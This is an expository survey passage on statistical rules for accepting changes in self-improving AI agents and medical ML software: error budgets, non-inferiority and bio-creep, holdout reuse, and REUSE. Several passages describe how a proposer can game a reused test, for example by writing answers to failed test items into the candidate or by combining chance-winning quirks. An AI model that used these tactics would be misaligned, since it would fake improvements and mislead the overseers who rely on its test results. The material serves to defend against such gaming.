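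At a tolerance of 0.001, screening alone led to at least one false acceptance in 76.5% of runs, and every one of those runs accepted a setting that was actually worse. Adding confirmation tests with a 5% error budget for the whole run eliminated false acceptances in all 2,000 runs and raised the average final score from 75.8% to 77.7%, but it also raised the number of comparisons per run from 320 to 2,848. A separate 5% test for each candidate also eliminated false acceptances, with slightly fewer comparisons, so the improvement here came from the confirmation tests, and dividing the budget only added comparisons. At a tolerance of 0.0001, screening alone led to no false acceptances.

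A second simulation included many candidates with no effect. The run-wide budget reduced the share of runs with a false acceptance from 3.4–4.0% to 0.15–0.20%, but nearly all of this reduction came from rejecting harmless changes. In the two settings with the smallest gains, the budget also cut the number of real improvements accepted per run from about 1.3 to 0.3.

The test itself caused some of the missed improvements. When the average gain was 0.1 on observations of +1 or −1, it accepted the candidate 29% of the time at the 5% level, but only 4.6% of the time at the stricter level reserved for the tenth test. No test with the same limit of 512 observations could have accepted the candidate more than 14.6% of the time at that stricter level.

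These simulations support Shawn's view when false acceptances are mostly harmless. A run-wide budget is more useful if one bad change can do lasting damage, for example by breaking a tool that later versions use.

In the image-classifier run, the two tests had significance levels of 2.5% and 0.83%, from an error budget of 5%. The candidate that passed gained 12.0 points on 12,804 audit images, close to the 11.9 points measured in its confirmation test.

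### Edits that change the task or break old abilities

An edit can change the conditions under which an agent works, for example by making it explore more files before it answers. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) extends Wu and colleagues' method to allow for this. The system runs the current and candidate versions on the same tasks with matching random seeds and calculates a lower bound on the candidate's gain that remains valid if testing stops early. It then subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the two versions' reward distributions. The candidate passes if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. The $k$-th test gets a share of the error budget proportional to $1/(k\log^2(k+1))$, which falls more slowly in long runs than $1/[k(k+1)]$.

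The penalty is valid only if someone knows how strongly an edit can change the agent's conditions. Sengupta acknowledges that nobody has proved the whole combination safe. In live coding experiments, the architecture solved four or five more tasks out of 52 with two strong models, but those experiments left out this gate to save time, so they don't show how well the gate works.

In *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) focus on edits that fix failed tasks but break others. Their rule estimates the gain on tasks the incumbent failed and the size of any change on tasks it solved. It accepts a candidate only if the gain exceeds the largest allowed loss on the solved tasks after allowing for possible estimation errors. The sum of the error probabilities across all steps bounds the risk for the whole run, much as in Wu and colleagues' theorem.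 The sum of the guaranteed gains gives a minimum improvement from the first version to the last.

In an experiment on data-science programming problems, this caution led the rule to accept only two of 288 proposed candidates, although about a third appeared to meet the targets on audit tasks. The rule had 48 validation tasks in each setting. At least one rejected candidate appears to have been a real improvement, since repeated runs put its gain on the audit tasks above 5.5 points at a joint confidence level of 95%. Cai and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of evaluations needed grows at least in inverse proportion to the gap between the incumbent's score and a perfect score.

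### Why the evidence must be fresh

All these guarantees require the test to keep its stated error rate given everything that influenced the candidate. For the sign test and the betting test, this means a useless candidate must win each disagreement with probability at most 1/2, given the history of the run. This condition holds when the test items are fresh and random but can fail when they are reused.

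Suppose a proposer reads 18 test items that the incumbent failed and writes their answers into the candidate's instructions. The candidate now has 18 wins and no losses, but it is no better at new items. Its p-value is 0.0004%, low enough to pass even the hundredth test under the $\delta/[k(k+1)]$ schedule. An error budget doesn't prevent this, because it only limits how often a candidate passes by luck.

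As with the majority vote on a leaderboard, the proposer doesn't need to see the items. Suppose it tests separate edits against the same incumbent and learns only whether each one scored higher. Each edit changes the outcome on 20 items and has no true effect. About 41% of these edits will score higher by chance, with an average of 4.3 more wins than losses. If the proposer merges 20 edits that scored higher, and they affect different items, the merged candidate will have about 243 wins and 157 losses. It would pass a Bonferroni-corrected test for 100 comparisons about 96% of the time, although its true gain is zero.

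Drawing new random items from a fixed pool for each test solves part of the problem. Wu and colleagues prove that their test remains valid for the average score on the pool, even if earlier tests used some of the same items. They tested their image classifier on random draws from a pool of 49,968 images. But the guarantee doesn't cover images outside the pool. For example, a candidate that contains the answers to 18 pool items is better on the pool but may be no better on other images.

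Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, give a guarantee with the same limit. Their method, BranchCert, tests a batch of candidates on a fixed set of tasks and divides one error budget over all rounds. In six recorded runs where a model rewrote its own instructions, BranchCert needed 19.4% of the scores on average and always reached a verdict consistent with the full set. The method must read the tasks in random order. When a related version read public benchmark results in a fixed order, 20.8% of its verdicts were wrong. On 500 new maths problems per run, the final instructions gained 4.9 points on average, so the improvement carried over to tasks outside the fixed set.

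Gao and colleagues instead make the test stricter on reused items. They assume that reuse raises a bad candidate's expected gain on those items by at most a chosen amount, set at 2 points in their main experiments. In one setting, the share of false acceptances was 23% with no correction, 10% with the 2-point correction and zero with a 6-point correction. They have no method for finding the right amount from the data.

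PACE has no such correction, although Shawn's loop reuses its test items in every round. Shawn leaves the effect of that reuse to be determined by experiment. Cai and colleagues require new reference data after each acceptance.

If every test used 17,000 fresh items, 100 tests would require 1.7 million. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* describes a setting where this is feasible, because a simulator can generate new studies for every update. A loop with a fixed benchmark can't generate new items, but it can use the same items for more tests by limiting how much information each test gives the search.

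## When each change only has to be no worse

The tests described so far accept a candidate only if it appears better than the incumbent. But people also change systems to make them faster, cheaper or simpler, for example by shortening a prompt or switching to a smaller model, and they will accept a small loss of quality in return. An error budget gives little protection here, because many small losses can add up to a large one even if every decision was correct.

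### Testing for an acceptable loss

Drug trials often use a non-inferiority test, which is meant to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one. The tester first chooses a margin $\varepsilon$, the smallest loss that would be unacceptable. A loop can then accept a candidate only if the data rule out a loss that large. If $\hat g$ is the measured gain on $n$ items and the two versions disagree on a share $d$ of them, the acceptance rule is

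$$\hat g - z_\alpha\sqrt{d/n} > -\varepsilon.$$

This is the same as making Sun and colleagues' threshold $\gamma$ negative. The test now limits the chance of accepting a candidate whose true loss is $\varepsilon$ or more.

The earlier sample-size formula still applies, with $\Delta+\varepsilon$ in place of the true gain $\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is negative if the candidate is worse. With 10% disagreement and a 1-point margin, a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent needs about 6,200 items to pass 80% of the time. A candidate half a point worse needs about 25,000.

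Failing to find a significant loss is weak evidence that a candidate is no worse than the incumbent. On 500 items with 10% disagreement, a candidate that is truly 2 points worse will 59% of the time show no significant loss at the 5% level. A non-inferiority test with a 1-point margin on the same items would accept only candidates that scored at least 1.3 points higher than the incumbent, so 500 items are too few for such a narrow margin.

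### How acceptable losses add up

Suppose a system starts with a true score of 80%, and each of 20 changes makes it half a point worse. The loop tests each change on 25,000 fresh items with a margin of 1 point. The table gives the probability that each change passes if the loop has accepted all the earlier ones, assuming 10% disagreement in every comparison.

| Change | True score afterwards | Passes against the latest version | Passes against the original |
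|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 79.5% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 79.0% | 80% | 5% |
| 3 | 78.5% | 80% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 70.0% | 80% | practically never |

If the loop compares each candidate with the latest version and accepts all 20, it loses 10 points, even though each acceptance is correct by the test's own standard. A larger test set makes the decline faster because more of these harmful changes pass. With 10,000 items, 47% of them would pass, and with 100,000 nearly all would.

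The loop could instead keep comparing with the latest version and shrink the margin. To guarantee that 20 changes lose no more than 1 point in total, the margin would have to be 0.05 points. Each test of a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent would then need about 2.5 million items, 400 times as many as with a 1-point margin. Comparing with the original needs far fewer items, but it still requires an error budget, because each candidate that is 1 point below the original has a 5% chance of passing.

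The NanoGPT speedrun avoids the problem because every record has to reach the same target loss, so small drops in quality cannot build up from one record to the next.

Whether the true score declines also depends on the mix of proposals. If half of them raise it by half a point and the other half lower it by half a point, the test on 25,000 items accepts nearly all the good ones and 80% of the bad ones, so the true score still rises slowly. It falls once more than about 56% of the proposals are harmful. A share that high is plausible for changes made to save money, since a smaller model or a shorter prompt lowers quality more often than it raises it.

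### Approval policies for medical software

Researchers who study drug trials call this kind of decline bio-creep. It can occur when each new drug only has to be non-inferior to the last one that passed. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed letting manufacturers update medical software based on machine learning without a separate review of each change, provided they followed a procedure the agency had approved in advance. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, examined what such a procedure would need to prevent bio-creep. They considered the risk higher for software than for drugs, because software is quick to change and its developers can see earlier results before proposing the next version.

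Their policies judge diagnostic software on several measures, such as sensitivity (the share of ill patients it detects) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it clears). A new version is acceptable if it is at most $\varepsilon$ worse than the old one on every measure and better on at least one. Requiring an improvement on one measure does not prevent bio-creep. Suppose one change lowers sensitivity by 2.5 points and raises specificity by 1.25, and the next does the reverse. Both changes are acceptable when $\varepsilon$ is 5 points, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points.

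Feng and colleagues compared two simple policies that test each new version at the 5% level. "Reset" tests it against the latest approved version, and "Baseline" tests it against the original. They also designed two policies that limit errors over a series of changes.

One of these policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time, called the bad approval count. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to at least one previously approved version. If the policy makes no bad approvals, each new version is within the margin of the best earlier one on every measure.

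The other policy allows more bad approvals if the software is also making proven progress. It marks an approved version as a benchmark if a test has shown that the version is better than the previous benchmark. The policy limits two ratios. The bad approval ratio is the expected number of bad approvals divided by one plus the expected number of new benchmarks. The bad benchmark ratio replaces bad approvals with versions wrongly marked as benchmarks. Feng and colleagues did not divide by the number of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate that number by switching back and forth between two versions that are each acceptable relative to the other.

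Both policies combine three statistical methods:

- A group-sequential test checks the data on a candidate at several planned times as new patients arrive, and divides the candidate's error allowance among those checks. If the candidate has not passed by a deadline, the policy drops it.
- Gate-keeping compares the candidate with earlier versions in a fixed order, oldest first, and stops at the first failure. To approve a bad candidate, the policy would have to make an error at the first version for which the candidate is unacceptable. The probability of that error is at most the level of a single test, so the policy doesn't have to divide the level among the comparisons.
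- Alpha-investing sets the level for each candidate. The allowance spent on a candidate's tests becomes available again once those tests fall outside the window. Under the ratio policy, new benchmarks also add to the allowance.

In the simulations, the total allowance was 0.2 and the window was 15 time steps, with one new candidate per step. Spreading the allowance evenly gives each candidate a level of about 1.3%, compared with 5% under Reset. In the earlier example of a 1-point margin and a candidate as good as the incumbent, this raises the number of items needed from 6,200 to about 9,300. If the allowance had to last for 200 candidates, the level would be 0.1% and the number of items about 15,500. With an unlimited window, the count policy never recovers any allowance, so its tests become ever stricter and it eventually approves almost nothing. But a short window weakens the guarantee,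 because an expected 0.2 bad approvals per 15 steps could still mean nearly three over 200 steps.

### What happened in the simulations

Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times with a 5-point margin. The table gives sensitivity in per cent, and results for specificity were similar. The first two result columns are for the version in use at the end, and the other two are averages over the whole run.

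| Policy | Small losses, final | Ups and downs, final | Growing data, average | Large gains, average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Keep the original | 78.8 | 69.7 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| Approve everything | – | 71.1 | 92.2 | 79.0 |
| Reset (latest version) | 71.5 | 80.1 | 84.0 | 77.1 |
| Baseline (original) | 77.9 | 74.9 | 84.5 | 77.9 |
| Limit on bad approval count | 77.8 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.3 |
| Limit on the two ratios | 77.7 | 79.9 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

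In the "small losses" simulation, the manufacturer proposed changes over 200 steps that each gave up 2.5 points on one measure to gain 1.25 on the other, alternating which measure lost. The Reset policy approved about nine changes on average, and the classifier lost about 7 points on both measures. The other three testing policies each approved about one change, and the classifier lost about 1 point. Approving every change produced a classifier no better than guessing.

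Baseline failed when the proposals improved for 15 steps and then alternately got worse and better. It compared each proposal with the original version, which was so poor that a proposal could pass even after losing most of the earlier gains. Baseline approved about 42 changes in 100 steps, and in the worst window it made 6.3 bad approvals on average. The two error-limiting policies made no bad approvals in 50 runs. They approved about two changes each and reached nearly the same final sensitivity as Reset.

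This protection delayed the approval of better models. In the "growing data" simulation, the manufacturer retrained a model as more patient records arrived, so most new versions were better. Approving everything gave an average sensitivity of 92.2%, about 10 points more than either error-limiting policy. Both policies had nearly caught up by the end, reaching about 95% compared with 96%, because the improvements eventually became large enough to detect. The ratio policy gained little from its extra flexibility because it rarely found a new benchmark.

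The policy did slightly better when each candidate was 4 points better than the latest approved version on both measures. Even then, its average sensitivity was 1.4 points below Reset's. The study's text gives a 4-point difference between the final versions under these two policies, but its results table lists both at 80.2%.

The policies are much less reliable when the patients or the disease change over time. In one simulation, every candidate was worse than the current version on average but looked better in some periods. The count policy approved such candidates and ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the original version would have had 77%. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of versions is reasonably stable before using either policy. They conclude that no automatic policy of this type can limit errors indefinitely without large losses in performance. They suggest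 that experts review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy handling the changes in between.

All of these guarantees depend on newly collected monitoring data. The policies test each candidate only on patients who arrive after the manufacturer has proposed it, so the candidate cannot have adapted to the test cases. Even in medicine, new data can be slow to arrive. For a blood test meant to detect cancer early, the correct answer was whether a doctor diagnosed cancer within 30 months. In 2022, Feng and a different group of colleagues studied the reuse of test data.

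### What the FDA recommends

The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2024; current edition 2025) gives non-binding recommendations for what a plan should contain.

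The 2024 text recommends comparing each modified device with both the original and the last modified version. The plan should also describe the cumulative impact of all the changes, which the manufacturer has to estimate before making them. In one of the agency's hypothetical examples, a manufacturer retrains software that warns of a patient's sudden decline. The new version must have a significantly lower false-alarm rate, and its sensitivity must stay within a non-inferiority margin of the original device's. The total acceptable loss of sensitivity is therefore limited to one margin, however many times the manufacturer retrains the software.

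A related rule applies when a manufacturer seeks clearance for a device by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change control plan, the manufacturer must compare the new device with the older one as it was before any changes under that plan. The reference can still move over the years, but only to a version that the FDA has cleared in a later submission.

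The FDA addresses repeated use of test data in a single question, asking manufacturers that plan it what will prevent bias from developers "learning substantial information about the test data set and results". It prescribes no method and sets no limit on reuse. A manufacturer must not implement a change that fails its test, but may test again if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan.

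### Which version to compare with

Suppose a self-improving agent has risen from 70% to 80%, and its acceptance rule allows a loss of up to 1 point. If the loop compares candidates only with the latest version, the agent can decline without limit in small steps. If it compares them only with the original, a single change can take the agent from 80% to just above 69%. Comparing them with both versions prevents the sudden drop, but the agent can still lose all 10 points it gained through 20 changes that each lose half a point.

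To protect the gains, the reference has to move up when the agent improves and stay there when the agent gets worse. One way to do this is to compare each candidate with every version accepted so far. An option that needs fewer comparisons, based on Feng and colleagues' benchmarks, is to compare it with only the latest version and the last one that passed a test for being better. Apart from testing errors, the agent can then fall at most about one margin below its last proven improvement. Gains too small to pass that test remain unprotected.

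Comparing a candidate with an old version usually takes more test items than comparing it with a recent one, because the old version tends to disagree with the candidate on more items. For a 1-point margin and a candidate exactly as good as the reference, 5% disagreement requires about 3,100 items and 30% requires about 18,500. The loop also has to keep the old version working and run it alongside the candidate, which may be impossible if the old version relied on a model that the provider has withdrawn. If the loop selected the old version using the same test items, lock-in may make it reject candidates that are just as good on new tasks.

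## Telling the search only whether a candidate was accepted

A search can adapt to the test items only through the information it receives about them. If the loop returns only whether each candidate was accepted, the search can follow only a limited number of paths. Counting those paths shows how much stricter the test must be on reused items than on fresh ones.

A search can overfit the test set even when the scores are hidden and it sees only whether each candidate was accepted. In the earlier example of small edits, the search used only these decisions and still built up a false gain of 8 points on 1,000 items after 100 rounds. The acceptance rule therefore also has to allow for what the decisions reveal about the test set.

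### Counting the possible transcripts

If the operator fixes the proposer's random choices in advance, for example with a random seed, the next candidate depends only on the transcript, which is the sequence of accept and reject decisions so far. The operator could feed the proposer every possible transcript and list every candidate it would produce, without using the test set. The test items are therefore a fresh sample for every candidate on the list, including the one the real run produces.

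This is now an ordinary multiple-comparisons problem, with one comparison for each entry on the list. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) state the general rule in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If an analysis goes wrong with probability at most $\beta$ for each fixed input, and earlier results can lead to at most $N$ different inputs, then it goes wrong with probability at most $N\beta$. Their SparseValidate method answers yes-or-no questions about a holdout set. It relies on most answers being the expected one, so that the full sequence of answers has a short description.

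For one fixed candidate, the true score lies within the same Hoeffding interval that a race uses. Dividing the error rate $\delta$ equally among $N$ candidates gives each interval, on $n$ items, a half-width of

$$\varepsilon=\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A sequence of $T$ decisions has $2^T$ possible transcripts, but only $\binom Tj$ contain exactly $j$ acceptances. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) uses this count to calculate an interval for the true score of each accepted version. The paper's loop always accepts the first candidate because it has nothing to beat, so at most $\binom{T-1}{j-1}$ transcripts can lead to the $j$-th accepted version. The table shows the half-widths of these intervals for 50 tests on 5,000 items, with a 5% error budget divided equally among seven acceptances.

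| Accepted version | Possible transcripts | Half-width, points |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 49 | 3.1 |
| 4 | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 7 | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

Because $N$ appears inside a logarithm, 14 million transcripts only double the half-width. But the operator must set the limits of 50 tests and seven acceptances before the run, because choosing them afterwards to suit the result would invalidate the count.

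For items scored right or wrong, Bertran and colleagues also give a tighter interval, which uses the fact that scores far from 50% have lower variance. At a measured accuracy of 94%, the interval for the seventh version runs from 2.5 points below the measured score to 2.0 points above it.

Accepting many candidates reveals much more about the test set. The small-edit loop accepted about 26 of 100 candidates on 1,000 items. With 26 acceptances, the formula gives an error bound of 17 points at the 5% level, about twice the loop's false gain.

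### The Ladder

People often want to see a score as well as a decision. Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder to publish scores on a competition leaderboard without revealing much about the test items. It works as follows:

1. The organiser chooses a step size $\eta$, for example 1 point.
2. The Ladder scores each new submission on the test set and compares it with the published score.
3. If the new score is higher by more than $\eta$, the Ladder rounds it to the nearest multiple of $\eta$ and publishes it.
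4. Otherwise, it shows the old published score again.

With a step of 1 point and a published score of 70%, a submission that scores 70.6% leaves the published score unchanged. A submission that scores 71.3% raises it to 71%, and the next submission then needs more than 72% to raise it again.

The published score can rise only about $1/\eta$ times, because every rise is roughly a full step or more. To describe a transcript, it is enough to list when each rise happened and what the new score was. Counting these descriptions leads to the error bound. After $t$ submissions, the probability that the published score differs from the best true score so far by more than $\varepsilon+\eta$ is at most

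$$\exp\!\left(-2\varepsilon^2n+\left(\frac1\eta+2\right)\ln\frac{4t}{\eta}+1\right).$$

A smaller step makes the published score more precise but lets it rise more often, and each rise reveals something about the test set. With the best step size, the Ladder's error for $k$ submissions is at most of order $(\log(kn)/n)^{1/3}$. An ordinary leaderboard's error can be of order $\sqrt{k/n}$, which grows much faster with the number of submissions. No method can do better than order $\sqrt{\log k/n}$, even if all the submissions are fixed before the first test.

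The constants make the guarantee weak on small test sets. For 50 submissions and 5,000 items, it allows an error of more than 18 points at the 5% level, even with the best step size. This also explains how Chaibub Neto and colleagues could defeat a form of the Ladder with nearly 10,000 submissions. Their leaderboard used about 40 data points, far too few for the theorem to give any protection.

A good step size is hard to choose in advance, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that doesn't need one. It compares the new submission with the previous best item by item, calculates the standard deviation $s$ of the differences, and publishes a new score only if the improvement exceeds $s/\sqrt n$, which is one standard error. The required improvement shrinks as the two submissions become more similar.

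On fresh items, a worthless candidate would pass this test about 16% of the time. Blum and Hardt call the test a heuristic because it doesn't correct for adaptivity or the number of submissions. It still withstood their majority-vote attack on 4,000 labels. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so the attacker gets only about $\log k$ useful answers from $k$ random lists.

They also replayed 1,785 submissions from a photo-quality competition on the website Kaggle. The Ladder produced nearly the same ranking as Kaggle's leaderboard, and the differences were not statistically significant. The original leaderboard had shown little overfitting, so the replay mainly shows that the Ladder does no harm when nobody attacks it.

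### How many changes one test set can judge

Software teams often test every change to their code automatically before merging it. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) presents a system that does this for machine learning models. Users specify a condition, such as an accuracy gain of at least 2 points, an error tolerance, a reliability level and the number of changes to be tested. The system calculates how many test items this requires and returns only "pass" or "fail" for each change.

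For $H$ changes, the system divides the error budget among all $2^H$ possible transcripts. The number of items needed to estimate one model's accuracy to within $\varepsilon$ is

$$n=\frac{H\ln2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 32 changes and 99.99% reliability, this gives a reused test set of 6,279 items for a tolerance of 5 points and about 157,000 for 1 point. Using a new test set for every change would take about 81,000 items in total at the 5-point tolerance. Each additional change adds about 139 items to the reused test set, whereas a separate test set for it would need more than 2,500.

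Comparing two models takes less data when they disagree on few items. If they disagree on at most 10% of items, about 67,000 items are enough to judge 32 changes to within 1 point, compared with about 642,000 for a method that ignores how rarely they disagree. The team also needs labels only for the items on which the models disagree, about 2,200 per change.

The system has another mode that replaces the test set after every pass. Until then, the test set's transcript contains only failures, so only $H$ transcripts are possible instead of $2^H$. For the same comparison, each test set needs about 29,000 items. This mode uses less data overall only if at most one of the 32 changes passes, since two passes would require three test sets. But the system can give each retired test set to the developers, who may study its items freely.

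In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022) looked for a less wasteful way to divide the budget. With 15 changes, the tree of possible decisions contains 32,767 ($2^{15}-1$) comparisons. Dividing a 10% budget equally gives each comparison a level of 0.0003%, although the run will make only 15 of them.

When their methods approve a change, they pass its error allowance on to later tests. This is safe because the budget limits the probability of at least one false approval. If the approval was correct, that test could not have caused a false approval, so its allowance is still available. If the approval was wrong, the run already contains a false approval, and further ones don't count against the budget.

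Two of the methods also use the similarity between successive versions. If two candidates give nearly the same answers, they will usually be lucky on the same items, so testing both adds little risk. One method accounts for this similarity within each run of consecutive rejections. In the other, the developer specifies in advance a series of updates that does not depend on test results. The closer the actual updates stay to this plan, the smaller the correction.

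Feng and colleagues first simulated a developer who tried to overfit 100 test cases with 50 modifications. The starting model was the best possible, so every approval was a mistake. Testing each change at the 10% level, without further correction, led to the approval of at least one inferior model in 75% of runs. By the end, those tests indicated a gain of at least 0.02 in AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, but the true AUC had fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected methods kept the error rate at or below 10%.

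In another simulation, most of the 15 changes were real improvements and the test set had 800 cases. With the equal division, an average of two changes were approved. Passing on the allowance raised this to 4.5, accounting for similarity within rejections gave 5, and using the advance plan gave 5.5. The methods ranked in the same order, with smaller differences, on real intensive-care data, where models predicted dangerously low blood pressure 30 minutes ahead.

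### REUSE: an error budget for every possible history

REUSE, which Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, applies transcript counting to self-improving agents. It relies on two assumptions:

- The test items are independent random draws from the tasks of interest, and had no influence on the initial system, the development data or the proposer's random choices.
- The proposer learns about the test items only through the accept and reject decisions.

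The proposer may otherwise use any method and any other data. The independence assumption fails if a model saw the test items during training.

In round $t$, REUSE compares up to $K$ candidates with the incumbent using the exact sign test. Suppose the loop has accepted $p$ changes so far. Those acceptances could have fallen in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, so there are $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ possible histories. With a total error budget $\alpha$, each comparison gets

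$$\delta_{t,p}=\frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)\,\binom{t-1}{p}K^{p+1}}.$$

The extra factor of $K$ covers the choice among the current candidates. Multiplying $\delta_{t,p}$ by the number of histories and by $K$ leaves $\alpha/[t(t+1)(p+1)(p+2)]$, and the sum of this over all $t$ and $p$ is at most $\alpha$. A false acceptance in the real run requires an error in at least one of these comparisons. This proves the theorem that, with probability at least $1-\alpha$, every change REUSE accepts is a real improvement, however long the run lasts.

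REUSE splits each $\delta_{t,p}$ evenly between the sign test and a lower bound on the size of the gain. The sum of the lower bounds for all accepted changes is a certificate, a minimum for the total improvement that holds with the same overall probability. REUSE hides the certificate from the proposer during the run.

The test becomes stricter as the number of possible histories grows. If the candidate and incumbent disagree on a share $d$ of the items, the smallest gain that REUSE can detect is about

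$$\sqrt{\frac{2d\ln(2/\delta_{t,p})}{n}}.$$

The table gives this gain in percentage points for 10% disagreement, a 5% budget and one candidate per round. A candidate with exactly this gain passes somewhat more than half the time.

| Round | Accepted so far | 2,000 items | 10,000 items |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2 | 3.8 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.6 |
| 50 | 5 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
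| 200 | 5 | 6.3 | 2.8 |

With a test set of 10,000 items, 49 rejections raise the smallest detectable gain from 1.0 to 1.6 points. It would be 2.4 points if five of those rounds had ended in acceptance, and 2.9 points with eight candidates per round instead of one. When a loop reuses a test set, it is therefore better to test only a few large changes.

Sun and colleagues show that some increase of this kind is unavoidable, using an attack that relies only on the accept-or-reject decisions. The attacker gives each candidate a tiny real improvement and a random quirk that has no effect on its true score. The improvement is just large enough for the candidate to pass if the quirk happens to raise its test score. Every acceptance is correct because the candidate is really better, but it also shows the attacker which quirks raise the test score. The attacker then combines those quirks in a candidate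 with no real improvement, which will pass unless the threshold has risen enough. For a broad class of threshold rules with graded scores, the required increase has the same leading rate as in REUSE.

### The forest-cover experiment

The main test of REUSE was the forest-cover experiment that also compared the greedy rule with a 5% test. The program predicts forest type from map data in the Covertype dataset, such as elevation and soil. The proposer, a small language model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct), could change the program's model type, input features, preprocessing and settings. Sun and colleagues trained the candidates on 50,000 examples, gave the proposer feedback from 20,000 development examples and audited accepted changes on another 50,000.

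They compared REUSE with seven other rules, using 30 runs per rule at each test-set size. Five of the rules accept the highest-scoring candidate if it beats the incumbent by any margin, but differ in which version the proposer edits or what information it receives. The 5% test, modelled on PACE, tests each candidate separately. The Bonferroni rule divides the 5% across all 1,600 possible tests. All seven give the proposer the test scores. The table reports gains and optimism gaps as averages in percentage points, and false acceptances as totals over 30 runs.

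| Rule | True gain, 2,000 items | Accepted per run | False | Gap | True gain, 10,000 items | False | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Best of eight, editing the incumbent | 7.04 | 13.0 | 75 | 0.43 | 7.19 | 71 | 0.15 |
| Same, also showing the best past versions | 6.36 | 12.3 | 72 | 0.34 | 6.56 | 62 | 0.14 |
| Editing any past version | 3.89 | 6.4 | 34 | 0.06 | 4.03 | 18 | 0.01 |
| Editing one of the top four | 6.72 | 14.3 | 89 | 0.47 | 6.85 | 59 | 0.16 |
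| Editing the best of a random type | 6.46 | 12.3 | 71 | 0.40 | 6.37 | 44 | 0.13 |
| 5% test | 6.45 | 6.4 | 4 | 0.31 | 7.23 | 3 | 0.10 |
| Bonferroni | 2.35 | 1.3 | 0 | 0.21 | 6.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| REUSE | 7.02 | 3.2 | 0 | 0.05 | 7.19 | 0 | 0.06 |

With 2,000 items, choosing the best of eight led to 75 false acceptances out of 390, yet the final program was as good as the one from REUSE (average difference 0.02 points, standard error 0.25). False acceptances did little harm here because the worst of them lost only 0.89 points, and the loop had many rounds to make up the loss.

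The search may also have reached a ceiling. With 2,000 items, 22 of the 30 best-of-eight runs ended with gains between 7.0 and 7.4 points, and no run under the seven other rules gained more than 7.44. If most runs reach the same limit, a few harmful changes will hardly affect the final score. Such changes would matter more in a search that was still improving when it stopped, or in one where a bad change was hard to undo.

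REUSE's advantage in this experiment was a more reliable log of which changes had helped. With 2,000 items, all 97 of the changes it accepted had helped, compared with about four in five of those accepted by choosing the best of eight. The certificates guaranteed much smaller gains than the audit measured. With 2,000 items, the running certificate averaged 0.92 points, while the true gain was 7.02. A direct comparison of the final program with the first, using a separate 5% error budget, guaranteed 3.10 points on average because it allowed for estimation error only once.

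REUSE also searched differently, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the stricter test. Its proposer improved a draft on the development data, and the loop submitted the draft for testing only if it beat the incumbent on that data by at least 1.645 standard errors. In a later set of runs with the same settings and 2,000 items, REUSE used the test set only about four times per run. A variant that tested a candidate in every round also made no false acceptances, but it accepted only 1.0 change per run with 2,000 items and 3.3 with 10,000.

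The audit is also noisy: if two versions disagree on 5% of the 50,000 audit items, the standard error of the audited gain is 0.1 points. For the greedy rules, the audit may therefore have counted some very small gains as losses, or the reverse. The result for REUSE is more secure, since its smallest audited gain was 1.20 points with 2,000 items and 0.34 with 10,000. But 30 runs without an error are compatible with an error rate of up to about 10% per run, so the 5% guarantee rests on the proof and its assumptions.

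All of this evidence comes from one classification task with a small proposer model and a limited set of possible changes. A coding agent can make a much wider range of edits, including ones that break its own tools, and has far fewer test items available.

### Working without the failed test items

Many self-improving agents read the tasks they failed before proposing a change. From a log, an agent may learn that it ran the wrong test command or stopped before saving a file. An agent told only that its change was rejected gets none of this detail, and it can't tell whether the change was harmful or was a real improvement too small to detect. It may abandon a good idea because of one rejection.

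Separate development data can supply the missing detail. In the forest-cover experiment, REUSE's proposer received the current version's accuracy on the development set, its error rates on 14 subsets of that set, and the results of recent proposals. For a coding agent, the equivalent would be a set of development tasks with full logs and correct solutions. The proposer can use these tasks repeatedly without weakening the guarantee because they are not part of the test set.

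The proposer can still overfit the development data, which wastes tests on worthless candidates. Sun and colleagues caused this deliberately by reducing the development set to 500 examples and submitting any draft that scored higher on it. Over ten runs with 10,000 test items, REUSE rejected all nine submissions that had no true gain and accepted 47 real improvements. When the loop accepted every submission without testing it, five of the ten runs made at least one false acceptance. The final true gains did not differ significantly between the two methods.

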